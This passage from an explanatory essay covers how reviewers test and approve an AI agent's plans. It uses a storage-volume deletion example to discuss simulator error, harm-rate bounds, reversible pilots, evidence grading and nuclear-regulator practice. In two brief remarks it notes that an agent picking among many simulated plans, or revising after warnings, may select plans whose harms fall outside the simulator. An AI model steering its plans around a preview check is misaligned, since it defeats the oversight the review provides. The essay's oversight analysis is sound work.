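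These are good objections to how people choose a standard, but not to testing a model against one once it is chosen. A reviewer can deal with most of them by fixing the standard before the test and wording it so that the plan could fail. For the storage plan, the standard might be "During the next full quarter, no job in any account will fail because it cannot reach these volumes." One such failure would refute this. A quarter without any wouldn't prove that nobody needs the volumes, but Oreskes and colleagues accept that confirmation comes in degrees and that a model is more likely to be sound when many varied observations agree with it. Ten clean-ups in ten different accounts may therefore be better evidence than a hundred in one account.

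### Model discrepancy

If a forecast and the outcome differ, the error may come from the measurement, from a wrong number in the model, or from the structure of the model itself. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, published in 2001, gave the structural error its own term. Let c stand for the conditions of a run and θ for the model's adjustable numbers, set to their best values. Then

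r(c) = m(c, θ) + δ(c)
y = r(c) + ε

Here r is what really happens, m is the model's output, y is the measurement, ε is the measurement error and δ is the model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate θ and δ together from data. They usually treat δ as an unknown smooth function, so that similar conditions have similar discrepancies.

In the storage example, the simulator forecast a saving of $1,200 a month, but the company saved $1,000 because 20 of the 120 volumes were still under contract. If the price of $10 per volume is right, δ is −$200 for this clean-up. But an engineer who saw only the invoice could explain the shortfall equally well by lowering the price to $8.33 and leaving δ at zero. Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) call this the problem of identifiability in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*. Different combinations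 of parameter error, discrepancy and measurement error can account for the same mismatch. The choice affects the next forecast. If the company deletes 50 volumes with no contracts, the lower price gives a forecast of $417 a month, but the real saving is $500.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed with a simple example that leaving out δ can make the estimates both wrong and overconfident. Including δ gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but it recovered the true parameter values only when they also supplied realistic prior information about the discrepancy. In the storage case, the provider's price list would serve as that information, since it rules out $8.33.

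A fitted discrepancy can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. In an example from *Uncertainty quantification*, the simulator's output is 0.65x and the true value is 0.65x/(1 + x/20). The simulator's output is 5% too high at x = 1 and twice the true value at x = 20. Someone with measurements only near x = 1 could correct the small error there without learning how fast it grows.

### From measured quantities to unmeasured ones

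A reviewer usually wants to know about something nobody has measured yet, such as whether records will be missing at the next audit. Oliver and colleagues explain why a discrepancy δ fitted to one quantity does not carry over to another. Past invoices can supply a δ for cost, but not for missing records, because the two discrepancies may have different causes and no formula converts one into the other. Missing records would need their own δ, and there are no data to fit it or to test one that an expert proposed.

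Oliver and colleagues therefore put the error term inside the model, where the error arises. Their method needs a core theory that nobody doubts in the situation at hand, such as the conservation of energy, and attaches the error term to the less reliable components embedded in it, such as a formula for friction. Because the model uses the same component to compute both the measured and the unmeasured quantity, measurements of the first can inform predictions of the second. The modellers must then check whether the prediction depends on some feature of the component that they have not tested against data, and whether it uses the component outside the tested range.

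They demonstrate this with a weight on a spring whose motion a damper slows down. The model assumes constant damping. In the simulated "real" system, which the researchers wrote themselves, the damper's fluid warms up and the damping changes. The data are positions of weights with masses 1 and 2, and the task is to predict the top speed of a weight with mass 5. The outcome depends on what the modeller knows:

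- A modeller who thinks the model is perfect apart from two unknown numbers gets small errors, but some are far too large for the known measurement noise. At three of the nine times measured, the model gives the observation a credibility of about one in a million or less. The modeller has to reject the model.
- A modeller who knows that the damping is wrong, but not why, can widen the uncertainty until it covers the data. This modeller still can't say how the error will change with a heavier weight, so no prediction is justified.
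- A modeller who has noticed that the damper gets warm can reason that a heavier weight loses energy more slowly, warms the fluid less and so makes the damping vary less. The uncertainty fitted to mass 1 should then be more than wide enough for mass 5.

The third modeller can also test this reasoning. Fitting the model separately to mass 2 reduced the spread in the damping from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected, and the final prediction gave the true top speed a reasonable probability. The second and third modellers used the same equations and data, and differed only in that the third knew what caused the error.

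The doubtful part of the storage simulator is its assumption that an unattached volume has no user. An engineer could instead give each volume a small probability of having a user the simulator doesn't list. That probability affects both the number of attempts to attach the volumes, which the company can measure, and the loss of records, which it hasn't measured. But the engineer first has to suspect that there are unlisted users. Oliver and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect that a phenomenon is missing if nobody has recognised it and the measured quantities don't respond to it.

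The method is also hard to apply when the simulator is a language model. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. A learned simulator has no trusted core to separate from the doubtful parts, so tests on the real system are more important. Oliver and colleagues value these tests for any model, despite their cost, because they can reveal phenomena that nobody anticipated.

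### Patterns in the errors

The easiest tests use records the company already has. A pattern in the forecast errors suggests that the simulator has left out something relevant. Suppose the provider charges the owner of a volume a small fee when anyone reads from it, so the audit job adds a few dollars to the company's bill at the end of each quarter. Each monthly forecast is nearly right, but the four largest of the year's twelve errors fall in March, June, September and December. If the errors were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 495. An engineer who looked for the cause would find the audit job.

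Neither the total error for the year nor the average would have shown this pattern, because both are tiny. It is better to sort the errors by date, account, type of volume and size of plan, but someone who tries enough ways of sorting will find a pattern by luck. If the engineer checks for 50 independent patterns, each as unlikely as this one, the probability that at least one appears by chance is about 10%. The engineer should therefore confirm any pattern with new data or by finding its cause.

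This test can reveal hidden causes but not hidden effects. Without the reading fee, the audit job would not show up in the bills. The company also needs to go back to old previews and find out what happened afterwards, including to things outside the simulator. Hydrologists call this a post-audit. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits of groundwater models, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future. The failures usually happened because the modellers had misunderstood how the system worked, or because it later changed in ways they hadn't expected. Some had fitted their models to records too short to show the system's normal range. Five cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they are a warning against trusting a simulator just because it matches the past.

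Tracking even 50 randomly chosen approved plans for at least a full quarter would begin to show how often previews omit harms, which is still unknown.

### What 300 harmless runs show

Suppose the company has carried out 300 comparable clean-ups, and none did any harm. If each had the same probability p of doing harm, independently of the others, the probability of 300 harmless ones in a row was (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

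p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 harmless runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a record this good would occur no more than about one time in twenty. The upper limit after n harmless runs is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty harmless runs therefore give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give a limit of about 0.1%. If one of the 300 runs had done harm, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

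A harm rate of 1% per clean-up can still be too high, because it gives a 70% chance of at least one harm in the next 120 clean-ups.

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and each can easily fail:

- **The conditions stay the same.** If the first 300 clean-ups removed leftovers from test servers, they say little about volumes that hold business records. The conditions also change if the agent used to write one plan at a time and now picks the best of 100 simulated ones, because it may be selecting plans with harms that the simulator omits.
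- **The runs are independent.** Suppose the company counts 300 deleted volumes, but it deleted them in ten batches, and a mistake would have affected a whole batch. It then has ten runs, not 300, and the limit is 26%.
- **Someone would have seen the harm.** If people notice only half of all harms, the limit doubles to 2%. If they notice one in ten, it is about 10%. In general it is about 3/(ns), where s is the share of harms that people notice. If nobody could have noticed the harm, there is no limit at all.

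The share of failures that people report, s, is often the least certain number in the estimate, but the company can measure it roughly by causing harmless failures. For example, it could make 20 dummy jobs fail in various accounts and count how many their owners report. If they report six, s is roughly 0.3, and the limit after 300 clean-ups is about 3.3%. The dummy jobs should resemble the ones that matter, since people notice a broken payments page sooner than a missing archive.

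### Effects seen only once

The rule of three concerns one kind of event that hasn't happened yet, but a company may also want to know how often its plans will have effects of a type nobody has recorded. Suppose its engineers have recorded 400 effects of past plans and sorted them into types, eight of which have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, is that about 8/400, or 2%, of further effects will be of unseen types.

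This is because eight of the 400 records show a type of effect that appears in none of the others. Each of those eight would have been new to someone who had seen the other 399, and the next record should be new about equally often. The number eight is subject to chance, and treating it as a random count gives a range of roughly 1% to 4% for the rate of new effects.

The estimate gives the share of future effects that will be of unseen types, not the number of those types or how much damage they do. Two per cent could mean one fairly common unseen type or a hundred very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide effects into types. If they split "a job failed" into a separate type for each job, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. They should fix the categories before counting, at the level of detail where a new type would change a decision.

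Software testers have a similar problem, because they can never try every input to a program. In fuzzing, a tester runs the program on large numbers of random inputs and records which parts of the code each one reaches. Suppose that after a million inputs, five parts have been reached only once each. The chance that the next input reaches anything new is then at most about five in a million. If no input has caused a crash so far, this is also a rough limit on the chance that the next one does, since a first crash would be something new. The same reasoning applies to previews. If the 400 recorded effects include nothing catastrophic, the chance that the next effect is a catastrophe is probably no more than about 2%.

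Fuzzing also shows how the assumption of constant conditions fails. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it. A single input can therefore lead the fuzzer into a large unexplored part of the program, which makes the earlier estimate too low. An estimate based on the 400 effects can become too low in a similar way when a company gives its agent wider permissions after a run of good results, because those effects came from an agent that could do less.

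Effects that occur together cause a different error. Suppose three of the types each have six records, all from a single outage. None of them counts as a type seen once, although in a sense each happened only once. Counting each type once per plan raises the number of types seen once from eight to 11 and lowers the number of records from 400 to 385, so the estimate becomes 2.9%.

Like the earlier estimate from two teams' lists, the Good–Turing estimate leaves out anything nobody could find, such as failures in an account no one monitors.

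### Outcomes that should not change

The company can learn more from a pilot, which carries out the plan on a small scale or in a form that can be undone. It needs to measure variables that the simulator does not store, or the pilot will miss the same effects as the preview. For the storage plan, these could include failed jobs in every account, denied access requests, complaints to the support desk and other departments' bills.

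Epidemiologists have a useful way of choosing some of these measurements. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) describes checks that can reveal bias in observational studies. One such check is a negative control outcome, which the treatment cannot affect. In research on influenza vaccines, for example, vaccination was strongly associated with deaths before the influenza season had begun. The vaccine couldn't have been responsible, so the vaccinated and unvaccinated people must have differed in some other way, which could also have distorted the results during the season.

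In a pilot, the engineers can list outcomes that should not change if the simulator is complete, and then measure them. For example, according to the storage simulator, deleting unattached volumes cannot make a job fail in another account. If jobs in other accounts start to fail when the pilot begins, the simulator may be missing some way that deleting volumes affects those jobs.

However, the jobs might have failed anyway. The epidemiologists know that a vaccine can't prevent deaths before the season starts, but the company is still testing whether its plan can affect other accounts. So it also needs a control that the plan could not possibly have affected, such as the number of failures in the week before the pilot. If failures were already rising then, the pilot probably isn't the cause.

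The measurement also has to exclude unrelated failures. Suppose other accounts normally have about 20 failed jobs a quarter, and the pilot causes three more. A total of 23 would not stand out, because a count that averages 20 often varies by four or five. But if the engineers count only failures whose error message includes the name of one of the 120 volumes, the normal number is zero, so three failures would be easy to notice.

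### Blocking the volumes for a quarter

Suppose the provider keeps no log of past attachments, so the company has to find out by experiment who uses the 120 volumes. It blocks all access to them instead of deleting them, which keeps the data intact, and waits. Anyone who needs a volume will get an error, and the company can lift the block within minutes.

If the block lasts 30 days from 10 January, nobody tries to use the volumes during that time. The company deletes them on 9 February, and the audit job fails on 31 March because the data it needs is gone. If the block lasts a full quarter instead, it is still in place when the audit job runs on 31 March. The company sees three refused requests, lifts the block on those three volumes and reruns the job the same day.

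Like an attachment log, the block has to cover a full cycle of the least frequent use the company wants to detect. The table shows the chance that a block starting on a random date includes at least one run of a regular job.

| How often the job runs | 30-day block | 92-day block |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 100% | 100% |
| Every month | 99% | 100% |
| Every quarter | 33% | 100% |
| Every year | 8% | 25% |

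The longest quarter has 92 days, and a few more days would allow for a job that runs late. The block costs the company $1,200 a month in postponed savings, or about $3,600 for the quarter. A company that can't wait that long should at least choose a 30-day period that includes the end of a quarter, when periodic jobs tend to run.

Blocking only a sample of the volumes would probably miss the audit job. If the company blocked 12 of the 120 volumes at random for a full quarter, it would have a 27% chance of including at least one of the three audit volumes. If it blocked them for only 30 days, the chance of discovering the audit job would fall to 9%. The company can lift the block at any time, so it has less reason to use a small sample than it would if the pilot could do lasting damage.

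The block should record every refused request and which account sent it, so that the company doesn't have to rely on complaints. A badly written job might ignore the error and produce an empty report that nobody reads for months. The error message should also name someone to contact, because an auditor with a deadline needs the volumes back quickly, and even a reversible pilot can do harm if nobody answers.

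Blocking access to the volumes tests only whether anyone tries to use them. The company still has to do the separate legal check and look for backups tied to the volumes, since the block leaves those backups in place.

To cover yearly jobs, the company could add a second stage for the 117 volumes that nobody tried to use during the quarter. It would copy them to archive storage, delete the originals and keep the copies for nine more months. At the earlier price of $2 a month each, this would cost about $2,100, compared with about $10,500 for keeping the originals. Before deleting anything, an engineer should restore one copy and run a job on it. A restored volume may have a new identifier, in which case a job that looks for the old one will still fail.

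## Deciding on the plan and recording the assumptions

By this stage a reviewer has a preview, a list of what it leaves out, some evidence about whether that list is complete, and perhaps the results of a pilot. There are four possible decisions:

- Approve the plan as it stands. This makes sense when finding out more would cost more than the risk it could remove.
- Ask for information, if a record or a person already has an answer that could change the decision.
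- Allow a limited reversible step, if nobody has the answer and only carrying out part of the plan would reveal it.
- Refuse, if the plan isn't worth its risk and no question or smaller step is likely to change that.

### Approving now or piloting first

Let p be the risk of harm that remains after the preview, L the loss if the plan does harm, c the cost of a pilot including the delay, and s the share of harms that the pilot reveals in time to prevent the loss. The expected costs are

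Approve now: pL
Pilot first: c + p(1 − s)L

so the pilot is worth its cost if L > c/(ps). This ignores any harm the pilot itself does.

Piloting the plan by blocking the 120 storage volumes for three months costs $3,600 in postponed savings. This example assumes that the pilot would reveal three-quarters of harms and that the risk after a clean preview is 3.6%, the earlier figure for a coverage of 0.7. If the only loss is $15,000 to reconstruct three volumes, approving now has an expected cost of $540, compared with $3,735 for piloting first. If a failed audit would cost $500,000, the expected cost is $18,000 for approving now and $8,100 for piloting first.

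A cheaper reversible step would be to delete the volumes now but keep archive copies for three months, which would cost $720. The table shows how large the loss must be for each step to be worthwhile, assuming the copies also prevent three-quarters of the losses.

| Coverage (q) | Risk after a clean preview | Block for a quarter if the loss exceeds | Keep copies if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
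| 0.2 | 8.3% | $58,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | $133,000 | $27,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.1% | $437,000 | $87,000 |

A reviewer who knows only that coverage is between 0.2 and 0.95 can still decide many cases. A $500,000 loss justifies the block at any coverage in that range and a $15,000 loss never does, so a better estimate of coverage matters only for losses in between.

Asking for information is often cheaper than either step. If reading the attachment log takes $200 of an engineer's time and would reveal 60% of harms, then at a coverage of 0.7 it is worth doing for any loss above about $9,200, so the company should read it even with only $15,000 to lose.

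Delay can also be expensive. If the plan were a security fix and waiting a quarter cost $50,000, the loss would have to exceed about $1.8 million to justify the wait. Expected cost is the wrong measure for a loss the company could not survive, since a 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100,000. A reviewer may reasonably refuse a plan that risks such a loss, even if it looks profitable on average.

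### Whether a step can be undone

Classical planning counts an action as reversible if further actions can restore the starting state. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a safety method for agents that use outside tools, describes later work that treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Its own method works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a reviewer can inspect it before approving anything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into classes, ranging from those that don't change the outside world and need no undoing to irreversible ones, for which no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. It also gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the available tools and is known before the task begins. A reviewer should still check the individual actions, because the ratio can hide a single irreversible deletion.

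The recovery sequence needs as much scrutiny as the preview, because it may restore only the state that the model stores. In the storage simulator, creating 120 empty volumes with the same names and prices would restore every state variable, so the deletion would count as fully reversible even though the data would be gone.

### Stating what a simulated run supports

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a standard form for claims based on bounded tests of AI systems, including simulators, digital twins and supervised trials. The form separates what happened in the test from what someone wants to conclude about the real world. For the storage preview, its main parts would be:

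- Tested property: the plan deletes no volume that a server has attached.
- Scenarios run: one deletion of 120 volumes, starting from this morning's inventory.
- Uncertainty: no random error, because the simulator is deterministic, but an unknown chance that an omission matters.
- Assumptions: those that connect the run to the real deletion.
- Deployment claim: deleting the volumes will harm nobody.

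The form also records how the testers measured the result and how they could intervene. Singh and colleagues divide the assumptions into six types. Fidelity assumptions concern how well the sandbox represents the relevant mechanisms, and coverage assumptions concern which events the testers ran (a narrower meaning than q). Observability assumptions identify what the monitors cannot see. Containment assumptions limit the harm the test itself can do, transfer assumptions justify applying its results to the real setting, and governance assumptions specify who reviews the evidence and how it is used in the decision.

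The storage claim immediately looks weak when it is written this way, because the simulation covered only one morning and one account. An engineer who later finds the audit job will also know which assumptions were wrong.

### The weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence for a claim on up to fifteen dimensions, such as timing, reproducibility and containment, as strong, moderate, weak or absent. Evidence too unclear to grade counts as absent. Under their rule, a deployment claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary dimension:

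grade of claim D = lowest grade among the dimensions that D needs

A dimension is necessary if its failure alone would invalidate the argument. In one worked case, an agent completes many tasks in simulated websites and tools. These tests can provide strong evidence on observability and reproducibility. But concluding that the agent is safe to use with real accounts also requires evidence that permission controls will contain it there. The example has no such evidence, so the claim's grade is "absent". Running ten times as many simulated tasks would not raise the grade. The tests support only the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

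The rule seems to go wrong when strong containment makes up for weak prediction, but Singh and colleagues answer that a safeguard changes the claim the rule applies to. A company with almost no idea who uses its volumes can sensibly block access to them for a quarter because it can lift the block within minutes. It would need a good prediction of who uses the volumes to claim that deleting them will harm nobody. For the block, it only has to claim that any harm will be small and brief, which requires evidence that people will notice a refused request, that somebody will respond, and that lifting the block restores access.

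This answer works only if the safeguard doesn't depend on whatever made the prediction weak. Singh and colleagues give the example of a safety monitor that uses the same sensor as the system it guards, so that one false reading defeats both. Grigorev's snapshots had a similar weakness and disappeared along with his database.

The rule can also be too lenient. If an argument has ten necessary assumptions, each independently 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only about 35%. Singh and colleagues accept that good grades on every dimension don't prove that the evidence is jointly sufficient. The rule also doesn't help much with backup arguments. If two independent checks each catch half of all harms, together they catch three-quarters, but neither is necessary in the rule's sense. The rule is most useful for rejecting claims and choosing what to measure next. A reviewer who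 needs a probability has to estimate it separately.

### How nuclear regulators treat omissions

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain how operators of nuclear plants should treat uncertainty when they ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a change. The document, NUREG-1855, concerns probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which model how accidents could develop and estimate how often they would happen. It distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge:

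| Uncertainty | Nuclear example | Storage equivalent | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | how often a component fails | the price of a volume | give the value a probability distribution |
| Model | how a pump's seals behave without cooling | whether a service's health depends only on its servers | try other credible models and see whether the decision changes |
| Completeness | accidents during shutdown, if the model covers only normal operation | what the volumes contain | depends on whether anyone knows of the omission |

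Completeness is a separate category because even careful probability distributions for every price and failure rate give no information about a hazard missing from the model.

Drouin and colleagues give the operator three options for handling a known omission. The operator can add the missing part to the model. It can change the proposal so that the missing part no longer matters, for example by leaving alone any equipment the plant relies on during shutdown. Or it can show that the omission is too small to affect the decision. This sometimes takes no calculation, as with the risk of an avalanche at a desert plant. Otherwise, the operator can calculate a bound from the worst credible outcome and its highest credible likelihood. The storage company could likewise add the attachment log to its simulator, remove the three audit volumes from the plan, or work out the loss if somebody needs all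 120.

A bound of this kind depends on what experts find credible. If physicists had been asked for the worst credible yield before Castle Bravo, they might well have still assumed that lithium-7 was inert.

Nobody can analyse an omission they don't know about, so Drouin and colleagues turn to protections that don't require knowing what is missing. Defence in depth provides several layers of protection in case one fails, and archive copies add such a layer to the storage plan. Safety margins leave room for error, such as keeping those copies longer than seems necessary. Monitoring after the change, such as watching for failed requests, can reveal unexpected effects.

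The NRC's staff also have choices much like the four decisions. They compare the calculated risk with a guideline and demand more justification as the risk approaches it. If the risk is about a tenth of the guideline or less, they ask for relatively little. If it is close to the guideline, they expect compensatory measures, and if it is well above, they normally reject the proposal unless the proposal lowers the plant's overall risk. They can formally request more information at any point.

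This approach is weak when the model is incomplete, because leaving out a serious hazard lowers both the calculated risk and the scrutiny. NRC staff therefore check separately whether the model's scope suits the proposal, and they can reject a proposal for an unjustified gap. This check matters even more for AI plans, since every clean preview shows a reassuringly low risk. A reviewer should decide whether the simulator's scope fits the plan before looking at the result.

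### An approval record for the storage plan

The NRC expects each application to explain why it excludes any part of the plant's risk model, and a record for an AI plan can explain its exclusions in the same way. In the example below, the company has read the attachment log, removed the three audit volumes from the plan and previewed deleting the other 117.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 4 May | Allow a limited reversible step: copy the 117 listed volumes to archive storage, then delete the originals. Deleting the copies needs a new approval. |
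| Preview | Run at 10:00 on 4 May with simulator version 3.2. The agent simulated six versions of the plan, and one produced a warning about an attached volume. |
| Computed | No server has any of the 117 volumes attached. The bill falls by $736 a month while the company pays for the copies and for 20 volumes under contract, and by $1,170 a month after that. |
| Carried over by default | The health of the tracked services, and the state of every volume outside the plan. |
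| Absent from the model | What the volumes contain, jobs in other accounts, and legal duties to keep data. |
| Claim 1 | No account attached these volumes in the past 12 months. Ground: the provider's log of all attachments. Expires at the next attachment. |
| Claim 2 | No account can attach them now. Ground: a block that the provider has enforced since 09:00, before anyone read the log. Expires if anyone lifts the block. |
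| Claim 3 | The company has no legal duty to keep the data. Ground: a written declaration from its lawyers on 1 May. Expires on 1 June, or when a new legal claim arrives. |
| Claim 4 | A copy remains usable after its original is gone. Ground: a test with a dummy volume on 3 May. Expires if the archive settings change. |
| Remaining doubt | An engineer puts the chance that someone needs one of these volumes at 2%. This is a judgement. |
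| What to watch | Errors in any account that name one of the 117 volumes, calls to the support desk, and the monthly bill. The storage engineer checks daily until 4 August, a period that includes the audit on 30 June. |
| What stops the plan | Before deletion: a refused request for a listed volume, a change to the list, an expired claim, or a preview more than eight hours old. After deletion: any error that names a listed volume. The engineer then restores its copy, and nobody deletes any copies until the company knows who needed it. |

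The entry about the six versions is there because an agent that revises a plan after each warning may only have moved the harm to something the simulator doesn't model.

### How such records fail

BP's June 2009 plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico shows how a document written mainly to obtain approval can contain outdated information. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, the 582-page plan named as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005 and listed defunct phone numbers for offices that help stranded marine mammals.

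The list of sensitive wildlife included walruses, sea otters and seals, none of which live near the Gulf. That looks like boilerplate, probably from a plan for somewhere colder. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from an advocacy group for public employees, adds that the federal government approved the plan although it contained no information on how to deal with a deep-water blowout. In April 2010 a deep-water well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP.

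A record can also mislead when every line in it is true. Singh and colleagues warn that omitting failed scenarios from a report can change the apparent scope of a test, even if the remaining data are authentic. They also warn against substituting paperwork for technical validation. A signature under "legal check complete" shows only that someone signed, so the reviewer still needs to know what the lawyers looked at.

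Software can prevent some of this by running the deletion command only while every claim in the record is current, so nobody has to remember when a claim expires. Boilerplate is harder to detect automatically, but a reviewer can ask whether each line would be equally true of the next plan, as "We considered effects on other systems" would be. A line such as "the log shows no attachments of these 117 volumes since last May" is specific to this plan. The company can also plant an obvious error in an occasional draft, such as a plan to delete 171 volumes instead of 117, and see whether the reviewer sends it back.
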